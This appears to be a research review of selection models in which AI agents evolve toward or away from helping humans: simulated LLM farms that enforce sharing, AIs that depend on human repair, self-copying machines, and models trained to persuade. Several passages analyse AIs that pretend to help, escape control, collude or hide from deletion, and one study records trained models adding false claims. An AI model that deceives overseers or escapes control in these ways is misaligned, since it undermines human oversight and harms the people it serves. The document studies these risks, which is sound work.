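| Zúñiga Bolívar | Other attitudes, same model | Not tested | Separate runs with errors | Not tested |
| Willis and colleagues | Agents using other models | Not tested | Separate runs with larger groups | Not tested |
| Kumar and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Eight more runs in the same world |

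Vallinder and Hughes found much the same pattern in separate runs where a gift grew by a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, so Claude's agents can evolve generosity under each of those payoffs. But a breeder needs to know whether evolved generosity lasts when the payoffs change, which separate runs don't test. To test this, someone would have to stop the selection after the tenth generation and then change the payoffs for the same agents.

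One of the evolved Claude strategies gives some idea of what such a test might reveal. If the recipient and its earlier partners each gave 60 per cent, the strategy gives about 79 per cent. If the recipient gave nothing, the strategy gives 25 per cent, whether the recipient refused to give or was too weak to, because the rule depends only on the amounts given. The strategy also includes a bonus for the last 14 per cent of rounds, which never took effect because the agents didn't know when the game would end. Selection therefore could not act on it. The bonus increases giving, but a rule to stop giving near the end would have survived just as easily.

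The experiments also do not show whether agents selected this way would cooperate with people. Vallinder and Hughes point out that AI agents working for different firms might cooperate by fixing prices at customers' expense. They ask how to produce agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a model in which agents can help humans and can refuse to trade with agents that don't help humans.

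## A simulated economy in which AIs police one another

AIs might help people because other AIs refuse to deal with those that don't. *Interactive Alignment*, by the Princeton economist Sylvain Chassang, studies this possibility in an imagined economy run entirely by AI agents. Humans write the agents' first instructions and then only receive what the agents send them. An agent that sends a lot has less left for copying itself, so selfish agents tend to spread unless the others can restrain them.

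### The farming game

The agents are farmers. Half grow barley, half grow hops, and beer requires both. In each round a farmer chooses a seed to plant, meets a random farmer of the other kind, and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets beer; otherwise neither does. Each farmer then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Some farms close at the end of the round, and a farmer's chance of filling a vacant place with a copy of itself is proportional to the beer it invested in expansion.

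In the mathematical version, a farmer that puts weight a on humans chooses the share s that maximises

log(1 − s) + a log s.

The first term is the value of its own expansion and the second the value of what humans consume. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s* = a/(1 + a).

A farmer keeps a share 1/(1 + a) for expansion and sends the rest to humans, so any concern for humans slows its growth. A farmer with a = 0 keeps everything, one with a = 1/4 sends humans 20 per cent, and one with a = 1 sends half. If everyone trades with everyone, selfish farmers grow twice as fast as farmers who share half, and soon replace them.

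Competition between groups does not favor sharing in this economy. Chassang contrasts his problem with a 2003 model by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and colleagues, in which people punish those who do not cooperate, at a loss to themselves. Punishment can spread in that model because groups that punish cooperate more and outcompete other groups. In Chassang's problem, the farmers do not benefit from the beer they send to humans, so a group in which everyone shares grows more slowly than one in which nobody does.

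### Four kinds of farmer

An altruist shares with humans and trades with anyone.

A first-order enforcer also shares its beer with humans, but trades only with farmers that share. This keeps selfish farmers from spreading only while enough farmers follow the rule about partners. A farmer that loses the rule still shares, so enforcers still trade with it, and it can also trade with any selfish farmer it meets. Selection never removes such a farmer, and slightly favours it when selfish farmers are present. Once fewer than half of the farmers check their partners, a newly arrived selfish farmer finds a partner more than half of the time. It invests all its beer, so it outgrows farmers that send half of theirs to humans. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations lost the ability to retaliate in much the same way once hardly anyone defected.

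Adding a rule about partners' partners only moves the problem up a level, because nobody checks whether a farmer follows the highest rule. Chassang proves that no finite number of levels is enough.

A recursive enforcer avoids this problem by requiring its partners to have the same rules it has, including this requirement. A farmer that drops any of the rules loses its partners, even if it still shares generously.

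A pragmatic enforcer behaves like a recursive enforcer only while its own kind is in a large majority. When it is in the minority, it trades with everyone and sends humans nothing.

### The two-thirds threshold

Suppose enforcers send half of their beer to humans and trade only with other enforcers, while selfish farmers send nothing. If enforcers are a fraction p of the population, an enforcer finds a willing partner with probability p and invests half of its beer, so it expands at p/2. A selfish farmer can trade only with other selfish farmers and expands at 1 − p. Enforcers grow faster when

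p/2 > 1 − p,

which means that they must make up more than two-thirds of the population.

This explains how recursive enforcement resists a few invaders. When 99 per cent of farmers are enforcers, they expand at 0.495 and selfish farmers at 0.01. But a small difference near the threshold decides everything. The table shows the percentage of farmers that share with humans, if each generation replaces the last in proportion to investment:

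| Generation | Enforcers, starting at 70% | Enforcers, starting at 65% | Altruists, starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 73 | 63 | 48 |
| 2 | 79 | 60 | 32 |
| 3 | 87 | 53 | 19 |
| 4 | 96 | 38 | 10 |
| 5 | over 99 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | over 99 | 2 | 3 |

Altruists always grow half as fast as selfish farmers. Enforcers decline slowly at first and then collapse, because as their share of the population falls they find fewer partners they will accept, and refusing to trade then harms mainly themselves. At 40 per cent of the population they grow a third as fast as selfish farmers, and at 10 per cent only one-eighteenth as fast.

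The threshold depends on how much enforcers give away. For a share s it is

1/(2 − s),

which is about 53 per cent if they send humans a tenth of their beer and 91 per cent if they send nine-tenths.

### Rare invaders and constant mutation

The usual test of evolutionary stability adds a few mutants, only once, to an infinitely large population. Recursive enforcers and selfish farmers both pass this test. Selfish farmers pass because a lone altruist grows more slowly than they do and a lone enforcer refuses to trade with anyone. The test therefore cannot show which of the two populations to expect after a long series of mutations.

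Chassang's other test uses a finite population in which mutations never stop. It measures the share of time the population spends in each state as mutations become rarer and rarer. The result depends on how easily each type can displace the other. Selection starts to favour selfish farmers once they reach a third of the population, but enforcers must reach two-thirds.

For N farms, with one replaced at a time, a single selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers with probability

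1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹.

The chance that a single enforcer takes over a selfish population is (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ times the chance that a single selfish AI takes over a population of enforcers. With ten farms and half of the beer going to humans, the chance is about 0.005 per cent for the enforcer and 2.6 per cent for the selfish AI. If mutations in both directions are equally common and very rare, the population consists entirely of enforcers about 0.2 per cent of the time.

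Humans could get more beer in the long run by asking for a smaller share. If enforcers sent humans only a tenth of their beer, the population would consist of enforcers about 28 per cent of the time. Humans would receive less beer while enforcers made up the population, but nearly thirty times as much in the long run.

However, enforcement that fails this test may still last long enough for practical purposes. With 100 farms and a share of one half, a single selfish mutant has about 4 chances in a billion billion of taking over, so if mutations were really rare, enforcement would outlast any period that humans care about. It would collapse quickly only if mutations were so frequent that a third of the farms abandoned the rules before selection could remove the first deserters.

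### Enforcing only from strength

Pragmatic enforcers avoid the losses that ordinary enforcers suffer in a minority. In a simple version, they refuse to trade with others once they make up half of the population, and start sending half of their beer to humans once they make up two-thirds. Their rates of expansion compare with those of recursive enforcers as follows:

| Enforcers' share of farms | Recursive enforcer | Its selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Its selfish rival |
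|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pragmatic enforcer always grows at least as fast as its rival. Chassang proves that if pragmatic enforcers wait at least this long before refusing to trade and share, then as mutations become very rare, they make up the whole population at least half the time.

He also calculated what happens in a population of 30 farms that can include altruists as well. With a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, non-selfish farmers made up 99.2 per cent of the population on average when the enforcers were pragmatic, but only about 0.5 per cent when they were first-order or recursive. With a mutation rate of 10 per cent, the figures were 66 per cent with pragmatic enforcers, 35 per cent with first-order enforcers and 33 per cent with recursive ones.

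These percentages make pragmatic enforcement look better than it is because they include pragmatic enforcers that are sending nothing. In this calculation the enforcers began to share only when they made up 85 per cent of the farms, so humans might receive little for long periods even though the population was on average 66 per cent non-selfish. Pragmatic enforcers also have no advantage when they make up less than half of the population, so they depend on chance or new mutations to regain a majority. Humans who need a steady supply might prefer enforcers that always share a little.

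The calculations with two types also assume that farmers regain a lost rule as easily as they lose it. Chassang thinks this is probably optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a written principle than to rediscover it. But language models were trained on a great deal of text about charity and business ethics, so they might sometimes reintroduce sharing by themselves.

### Farms run by language models

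To see how real AI agents behave, Chassang replaced the formulas with language models that follow written constitutions. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. Seeds of five colours yielded 1 to 5 units, depending on the farm, and a sixth, rotten kind yielded nothing. After trading, each farmer sent humans a share of its beer, in multiples of 10 per cent.

Forty farms closed each round, and each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won the place. Constitutions also changed within a farm's lifetime. Every round, each farm had a 25 per cent chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only what had happened to the farm that round. Every farm then revised its whole constitution, which could have up to ten principles of at most 50 words each. The constitution was a farm's only memory, so notes about good seeds and commitments to humans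 had to share this limited space.

In each simulation, all farms started with the same constitution. The altruist constitution had two principles, to return at least 50 per cent of the beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The first-order enforcer constitution added a rule to reject partners who did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent. Under the recursive enforcer constitution, farms also had to reject partners who were not selective themselves or did not demand selectiveness from others.

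The pragmatic constitution was milder than the theory suggests. A pragmatic farmer returned 50 per cent when its partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. Its restrictions on partners depended on the share of all beer that had gone to humans in the previous round. If that share was above 40 per cent, the farmer applied all its restrictions; otherwise, it required only that a partner return something.

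The main simulations used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with ten runs for each constitution. Both unconditional kinds of enforcement sent humans considerably more beer than altruism, with little difference between them, and pragmatic enforcement sent the most. Ten runs with Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, produced the same pattern. Earlier simulations with gpt-5-mini consisted of one run for each of two rewriting methods. In one method, the model chose among the principles that a farm already had, and in the other it chose among all ten slots, including empty ones. The table gives the percentage of beer that went to humans over the whole run:

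| Starting constitution | Qwen3-8B, ten runs | gpt-5-mini, existing principles | gpt-5-mini, all ten slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 16.9 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| First-order enforcer | 25.2 | 28.5 | 22.1 |
| Recursive enforcer | 27.1 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 34.4 | 39.9 | 42.1 |

With Qwen3-8B, humans received 4,741 units of beer from pragmatic enforcers, about twice as much as from altruists and 30 per cent more than from recursive enforcers. But sharing fell below its original standard during the simulations under every constitution, including pragmatic enforcement.

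In the gpt-5-mini run that rewrote existing principles, recursive enforcers shared more than first-order enforcers until about round 40, then collapsed more steeply. This resembles the two-thirds calculation. However, the ranking of the two types over the whole run depends on the rewriting method, and ten runs with Qwen3-8B showed little difference between them. The simulations therefore support the claim that some enforcement is better than none, but give little support to the theory's distinction between first-order and recursive enforcement.

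The farms did not become completely selfish either. In the gpt-5-mini runs, sharing tended to settle at 10 to 20 per cent. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, but the commitments in them had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Surprisingly, less sharing survived where the farms had started as recursive enforcers. Chassang suggests that strict enforcement may have delayed the takeover but selected for more selfish invaders, much as repeated attempts to delete escaped AIs would favour those that hide well.

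In the gpt-5-mini runs with pragmatic enforcement, many trades failed whenever sharing was high enough for farmers to apply their strict rules. In the run that rewrote existing principles, the pragmatic farms produced 12,448 units of beer, compared with 14,952 for first-order enforcers, and the amount reaching humans fluctuated. Chassang suggests that savings might smooth the supply. The problem may depend on the model, since about 85 per cent of trades succeeded with Qwen3-8B under every constitution.

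### What the simulations leave open

Chassang chose a very high mutation rate, 25 per cent, and rapid replacement of farms to make the simulations cheaper. A recursive enforcer starts with four principles, three of which concern humans or partners, so about 19 of the 100 farms would have one of those three rewritten in the first round. In the simple model, enforcement fails when a third of the farms stop following it. The simulations therefore test enforcement under very frequent mutation, and real agents that revised their instructions less often might follow them for much longer.

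As in Vallinder and Hughes's donation experiment, it is unclear how much of the change came from selection and how much from rewriting, because no control runs replaced farms at random.

How often each constitution mentions humans might also explain the results. The altruist's constitution mentions them in one principle, the first-order and recursive enforcers' constitutions in two, and the pragmatic enforcer's in three. The amount of beer that humans received follows the same order, with a near tie between the first-order and recursive enforcers. If a model failed to apply one principle about humans, another might still lead it to share. Testing a constitution that mentions sharing three times but allows trade with everyone could rule out this explanation.

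### Whether partners can see the rules

Enforcement requires farmers to know whom they are dealing with. In the game, partners can see each other's constitutions when they decide whether to trade. With the two weaker models, the simulation gave farmers a summary of their partner's commitments, but no record of what the partner had sent to humans.

A farmer could therefore profit from a constitution that promised to share if it then kept the beer. Suppose enforcers detect such a farmer with probability v and refuse to trade with it. In a population consisting almost entirely of honest enforcers, the liar expands at 1 − v and an honest farmer at 1 − s. Honesty wins only if

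v > s.

Partners have to catch more than half of the lies if the norm is to send half, but only slightly more than a tenth if the norm is to send a tenth. Recursive enforcement makes no difference here, because the liar has copied the recursive rule too.

Small deviations may be harder to stop than lies. In the simulations, enforcers were supposed to return 50 per cent but accepted partners who promised 40. A farmer that openly promised 40 per cent would keep all its partners without anyone breaking the rule about partners. It would have 60 per cent left to invest, so it would grow 20 per cent faster than one that returned half. At that rate, such farmers could go from 1 per cent of the farms to half in about 25 generations.

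The economists Ely and Szentes found a similar weakness in a market where firms buy machines that build other machines (*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A machine's software determines how many copies it makes of itself before it starts producing goods for people. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one copy, just enough to replace itself. If buyers understand the software perfectly, the price of machines that make more copies can fall so low that firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply.

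This protection fails if buyers see only a slightly noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. A machine that makes 1.01 copies has a small advantage, but its signal is almost the same as a normal machine's. Ely and Szentes show that as the excess gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage, so small enough deviations always spread. The only stable result is an economy in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. Market prices differ from refusals to trade, but enforcers who judge partners by imperfect evidence could have the same difficulty with farmers that share slightly too little.

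Chassang acknowledges that a published constitution may not govern every decision, and that checking could expose a firm's trade secrets. He replies that people form useful judgements of each other's morality without reading minds, and suggests requiring agents to publish their broad principles. This would help more against agents that drift openly than against agents that have learned to profess principles they don't follow.

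### Whether selfish farms need the enforcers

Refusing to trade with a selfish farmer works only if the farmer produces much less alone. Suppose a farmer without a partner could still make a fraction k of the usual amount of beer. A lone selfish farmer among enforcers would expand at rate k, and the enforcers at rate 1 − s. If the enforcers sent half their output to humans, they could not keep out a selfish farmer that made more than half the usual amount alone. Chassang accepts that his approach cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. He does not think it matters if most agents use models from a few companies, provided that the agents remain separate.

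Random meetings also help the enforcers, because a few selfish farmers hardly ever meet each other. If selfish farmers could find one another more than half of the time, even a very small number of them would grow faster than enforcers that sent half. Meeting one's own type protects cooperators in the donation game, but here it would protect the farmers that give humans nothing. AI agents that can advertise for partners online would probably soon stop meeting at random.

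### Control after the start

In the farming game, humans choose the first constitutions and then have no further influence. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich also consider such unsupervised reproduction dangerous. As long as people decide which agents to copy, the farming game exaggerates the difficulty.

Even a little human control could make a large difference. The enforcers that started at 65 per cent fell to 2 per cent in six generations. If humans had restored the original constitution to a random 5 per cent of farms in every generation, the enforcers would instead have slowly gained on the selfish farmers, reaching about 96 per cent after nine generations. The same intervention would have come too late if the enforcers had already fallen well below the threshold.

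In Ely and Szentes' model, people still own the firms and can unplug any machine, but they fail because they cannot tell exactly which machines to unplug. Restoring constitutions at random avoids this problem, but the agents would have to allow it. The farmers in Chassang's game have no reason of their own to allow it, because humans supply nothing the farms need.

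## A model of AIs that depend on humans for repair

Chassang's farmers need nothing from humans, but today's AI systems depend on people to supply electricity, replace broken hardware and restart them after a crash. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when he would be right.

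Even if AIs depend on humans for repair, helping can spread only if helpful AIs get something that the others do not. Suppose an AI spends some of its resources on maintaining the power grid. Every AI that uses electricity benefits, including rivals that contributed nothing, and the helper has less left for copying itself. In the farming game, other AIs rewarded helpful AIs with trade. In this model, humans reward them, mainly by repairing them first after a failure.

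### Failures that hit a whole lineage

The model follows lineages of AIs, such as a family of models from one company. The instances, or running copies, in a lineage share an inherited tendency to help humans. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either gives something up to help humans or puts everything into copying itself. Lo and Zhao call the second kind of instance self-directed. A cycle lasts between about three months and a year.

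Because the instances also share weights and infrastructure, a single fault or power shortage can disable all of them at once. Suppose this happens in one cycle out of ten on average. In a normal cycle, the number of helpful instances stays the same and the number of self-directed ones is multiplied by 1.2. In a cycle with a failure, humans restore most of the helpful instances but few of the self-directed ones, so their numbers are multiplied by 0.8 and 0.05 respectively. If a fraction f of the instances are helpful, the lineage's size is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.2f in a normal cycle and by 0.05 + 0.75f in a cycle with a failure.

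The table compares three lineages that each start with 1,000 instances and go through nine normal cycles and one failure:

| Share that helps | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a failure | Simple average | Instances after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.200 | 0.050 | 1.085 | 258 |
| 54% | 1.092 | 0.455 | 1.028 | 1,005 |
| All | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.980 | 800 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest average growth but ends up smallest, because one failure destroys more than it gained in nine good cycles. Growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The long-run size of a lineage therefore depends on the average logarithm of its growth:

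G(f) = 0.9 log(1.2 − 0.2f) + 0.1 log(0.05 + 0.75f).

A lineage with a higher G eventually outnumbers one with a lower G by any given factor. G is highest where a small increase in f gains as much in failures as it loses in normal cycles:

0.1 × 0.75/(0.05 + 0.75f) = 0.9 × 0.2/(1.2 − 0.2f).

Solving this gives f = 0.54, so selection favours a lineage in which 54 per cent of the instances help. The instances that help don't need to care about humans. Like insurance, helping sets the lineage back a little in most years and benefits it in a disaster.

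If humans cannot tell helpful instances from the others, they restore both kinds equally, so a failure multiplies both by 0.425. Helping then reduces growth in normal cycles and brings no advantage in failures, so the favoured share is zero.

The insurance also has no value if each instance fails independently. A tenth of every large lineage would then fail in every cycle, and the self-directed lineage would grow steadily by its simple average of 1.085. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), the basis for the new model, illustrates the effect of shared risk with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Valley nests succeed when it is sunny, which is three-quarters of the time, but all the young in them drown when it rains. Plateau nests succeed only in rain. In a simulation, a population that always chose the valley grew from 10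 to almost 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the next. One that chose the valley 75 per cent of the time reached 174 million after 25 generations.

### How well humans have to judge

People will sometimes repair the wrong systems. Suppose humans can restore 0.75 copies for each instance they help in a failure, and AIs can restore another 0.05 by themselves. A helpful instance receives human help with probability s, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. With perfect accuracy (s = 1), as in the example, the favoured share of helpful behaviour is 54 per cent. It falls to 41 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy and to 20 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy. Below about 74 per cent accuracy, which is still much better than chance, it is zero.

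When humans offer only repair, Lo and Zhao's formula for the favoured share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1).

Here p is the chance of a failure, c is the fraction of an instance's normal copies that it gives up by helping (one sixth in the example), and h is the AIs' capacity to repair themselves as a fraction of the human capacity. The formula applies when s is above one half, and a negative result means that selection favours no help. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The rest of the formula adjusts for the protection an instance gets without helping, either because humans repair it by mistake or because the AIs repair themselves.

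An awkward consequence of the formula is that engineers who make an AI more reliable also reduce its need for insurance. If they cut the chance of failure, p, from 10 to 1 per cent, the favoured share in the example would drop from 54 per cent to zero.

Rewards in normal times avoid this problem. Suppose humans also give the instances they favour extra computing power, worth a fraction B of their normal copies. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours helping all the time when

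(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

This condition resembles the one for helping relatives, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness. In the example, a reward worth 17 per cent of normal copies would be enough if humans judged perfectly, but at 80 per cent accuracy it would have to be worth 28 per cent.

### AIs that no longer need repair

AIs that can repair themselves have less reason to help, so selection can stop favouring help long before they are as good at repair as people are. In the example, even perfect human judgement cannot sustain any helping once the AIs' capacity for self-repair reaches two-thirds of the human capacity. If failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and helping reduces an AI's copies by 10 per cent from the normal number, the limit is about 20 per cent of the human capacity.

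These limits assume that instances of a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others do not. But copies of one model might well behave alike. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, the lineage could not spread its risk, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. In the example, selection would favour always helping, but only while the AIs' capacity for self-repair was below 24 per cent of the human capacity.

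A lineage could also protect itself, for example with backup hardware. In the example, an instance that gives up a sixth of its normal copies to help humans gains 0.75 copies in a failure. If giving up the same amount for backups gained it 0.8, selection would favour backups and no helping at all. The change would be abrupt, because in the model a lineage does best by relying entirely on whichever protection gains more copies for the same sacrifice.

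Even without better technology, AIs may outgrow the supply of human help. If their number rose tenfold while the total amount of repair people could do stayed the same, each instance would receive a tenth as much. In the example, the favoured share would then fall from 54 per cent to zero. The fall would be temporary, because an AI population that could restore only 0.05 copies per instance would shrink in later failures, and selection would favour helping again. But if AIs could restore more than about 0.19 copies per instance by themselves, their numbers could keep growing without human help. Lo and Zhao show that helping then eventually disappears permanently.

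### Leaving the judging to others

Somebody has to find out which AIs were helpful, which takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AIs, a person does best by letting others do the checking. But if too few people check, the AIs lose their incentive to help. In the example, if careful judges are always right and everyone else chooses at random, careful judges must make at least 49 per cent of the repair decisions before selection favours any help from AIs.

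The outcome is better if careful judges keep some of the benefit for themselves. Checking can then sustain itself, because more checking produces more helpful AIs, which makes checking more rewarding. But checking still dies out if the number of judges is below a critical level.

Lo and Zhao model careful judging as an inherited human trait that spreads or disappears over generations. This is hard to take literally, since people can change how they judge within months and governments can pay inspectors from taxes. The incentive to skip careful judging is more plausible among companies, because a firm that spends money on evaluating its AIs may improve the whole AI population while its competitors save the expense. Lo and Zhao accept that real institutions are more complicated than their two types of human.

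### Some help, but not enough

Selection may favour some help, but not enough for humans to survive. If one helpful act benefits human population growth by as much as one self-directed act harms it, AI activity does more good than harm only when more than half of the acts are helpful. The share in the example is 54 per cent with perfect judgement, just above this threshold, but falls to 41 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy. If a self-directed act did twice as much harm as a helpful act did good, more than two-thirds of the acts would have to be helpful, so even 54 per cent would be too few.

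While there are few AIs, human population growth can make up for such a shortfall. But if AIs can multiply faster than humans without human help, their influence keeps growing, and a lasting shortfall can drive the human population towards zero. In the model, this cannot happen if the AIs are completely unable to repair themselves, because a shrinking human population is less able to repair them, and failures reduce the AI population until humans can recover.

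Chance can also decide the outcome when a larger human population can offer more repair. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from the same starting point. In 52 per cent of them, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations. One of these runs had five failures in the first human generation, which slowed the AIs' growth and gave the human population time to grow. In a different run, with only one failure in that period, the human population declined towards zero.

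Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the requirements are by trying 400,000 random combinations of values, all with AIs that could not repair themselves. Selection favoured some help in 7.9 per cent of them, but enough help for human survival in only 2.4 per cent. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of normal copies raised the second figure to 36.4 per cent. These results suggest that rewards for good service could matter more than the order in which people repair systems. The percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real values.

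All these results assume that self-directed AIs harm humans. An AI that copied itself without taking anything people need would do much less damage, so the required share of help would be lower.

### When restrictions end

As long as people decide which AIs to copy, they can also restrict those that do not help. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes part of an AI's copies. Any penalty larger than what an AI loses by helping would be enough if there were no mistakes, but when there are, a severe penalty can favour AIs that only pretend to help or that copy themselves outside human control.

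In their example, helping costs 10 per cent of an AI's copies, pretending costs 15 per cent and escaping costs 20 per cent. Humans misjudge one AI in ten, but never catch those that pretend or escape. The table gives each type's growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed AI:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
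| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Genuinely helping wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, helpful AIs lose so much through mistaken penalties that pretending does better. If humans could halve their error rate to 5 per cent without making it easier to pretend, helping would win at any penalty above about 11 per cent.

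A suitable penalty can therefore produce a population that really helps. But helping still slows an AI's growth, so when the penalty ends, self-directed AIs grow faster again unless humans reward help in some other way. Suppose that at that point 99 per cent of AIs are helpful, the rest are self-directed, and both kinds grow at the rates in the invented example. If humans repair both equally, the self-directed AIs catch up after about 28 cycles, or between 7 and 28 years. Boudry expects people to control copying for some time yet, and these figures concern what might happen afterwards.

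The decline is slower if humans continue to favour helpful AIs, though less strongly than before. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, with 50 AI cycles in each human generation. In every case, at least 87 per cent of behaviour was helpful on average during the first human generation after the restrictions ended, so someone who monitored the AIs for 25 years might conclude that they would stay helpful. The long-run shares were only 48, 38 and 20 per cent, and the typical populations took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to approach these levels.

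These times could be overestimates. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, AIs that pass on what they learn adapt faster than those that change only through selection, and AIs that also search among variants of themselves adapt faster still, provided they learn effectively. If self-directed behaviour is advantageous, such AIs could find it sooner.

Learning can also protect good conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that counts how often its surroundings reward it for completing a task and how often for following a rule. Suppose it has seen the rule rewarded 80 times and the task 20 times, and it follows the rule 80 per cent of the time. If later training rewards only the task, it takes 60 more rewards to make the two counts equal, or 600 for an agent with ten times as much experience. But the agent with less experience breaks the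 rule a third of the time after only 20 of these rewards, and an agent that forgets old experience changes faster.

A built-in prohibition would prevent this erosion, but experience could not correct the rule if it were mistaken. A breeder could also try to remove every less helpful variant before the restrictions end, since selection can copy only variants that exist. This would work only until retraining or an error created a new less helpful variant.

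### Self-promoting machines under human control

Ely and Szentes reach a bleaker result for their market in self-copying machines, even though people still decide how much electricity each machine gets. If buyers knew nothing about the software, every machine would get the same amount of electricity, and any machine that made more copies than the others would spread. Even very accurate information about the software stops only the larger deviations.

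A calculation with invented numbers shows why. A normal machine makes one copy of itself. Buyers measure the number of copies with an error of at most 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily less likely. A reading above 1.1 therefore means the machine is abnormal, and buyers destroy all its copies. If a machine makes 1.05 copies, they catch it 12.5 per cent of the time. It leaves 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, surviving copies on average, so its line dies out. If it makes 1.01 copies, they catch it only 0.5 per cent of the time. It then leaves about 1.005 on average, so its line grows.

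Better measurement slows this down a great deal but does not prevent it. With the original error, the machines that make 1.01 copies would take about 930 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. If the measurement were ten times more accurate, even the fastest-growing deviation would take about 92,000 generations. An economy that is unstable in theory could therefore last long enough for practical purposes.

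The humans in Lo and Zhao's model can tolerate more error because they only have to distinguish AIs that provide a fixed service from AIs that provide none. A real AI could save a little by providing 99 per cent of the expected service, and people would almost always still count it as helpful. The model's accuracy threshold therefore does not protect against a gradual decline in how much help each act provides. The farming game had the same weakness when farmers promised slightly less than the norm.

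A Marginal Revolution post about an earlier draft by Ely and Szentes suggests three changes to their model. Rising costs might limit how far self-copying machines can spread, the machines might compete with other machines instead of taking resources from humans, and better contracts might give them a reason to serve people. However, the machines in the model follow a fixed program and would not respond to pay. Rising costs might limit their number without removing the advantage of those that make slightly more copies than the rest.

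Penalising small deviations in proportion to their size would be more promising. Buyers in the model have no reason to do this, because normal machines also produce readings slightly above one, but a regulator could charge every machine according to its reading. If the errors averaged out, a machine that made 1.01 copies would incur a higher average charge than a normal one, and a high enough charge could cancel its advantage.

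## Drift measured when models compete or rewrite themselves

The buyers in Ely and Szentes' market fail because they cannot see everything a machine does. An audience that cannot check a language model's claims has a similar problem. Researchers have measured how models change when they compete for such an audience. Others have studied agents that rewrite their own code or learn from experience. In a large incident in July 2026, a group of agents quickly stopped following its instructions.

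### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate, or two posts about the same news article. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred.

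The researchers used two training methods. In the simpler one, they adjusted the model's weights to make the message that most of the audience preferred more likely, and discarded the other message. In the second, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The researchers trained each model on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested it on 1,024 others. The baseline was the same model before training. GPT-4o compared every message with its source text and flagged harmful content.

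Training brought modest success. After text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie, and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of messages with each kind of harmful content before and after this training:

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
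|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| False information in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| False information in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. But competition does not always make a model less truthful, since false information in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter.

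The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from the simpler method and the second from text feedback. Its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in false information. The 14 per cent rise amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The change in Qwen's posts is more serious, at about 31 more false ones per thousand.

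El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, which is very close to the result with simulated customers. This makes the simulated customers a more credible guide to what people would choose, though the test did not measure whether the pitches deceived people.

The researchers told the models to be truthful and keep to the facts, but the increases still occurred. They recommend stronger governance and incentives that make companies bear the social costs of their AI systems.

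### Selection among messages

In this experiment, the audience selects messages and an algorithm then trains the model on the winners. A simple calculation helps separate the two steps. Suppose a fraction p of the messages contains a false claim, and the audience prefers a false message to a truthful one with probability w. Among the winning messages, the fraction with a false claim is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

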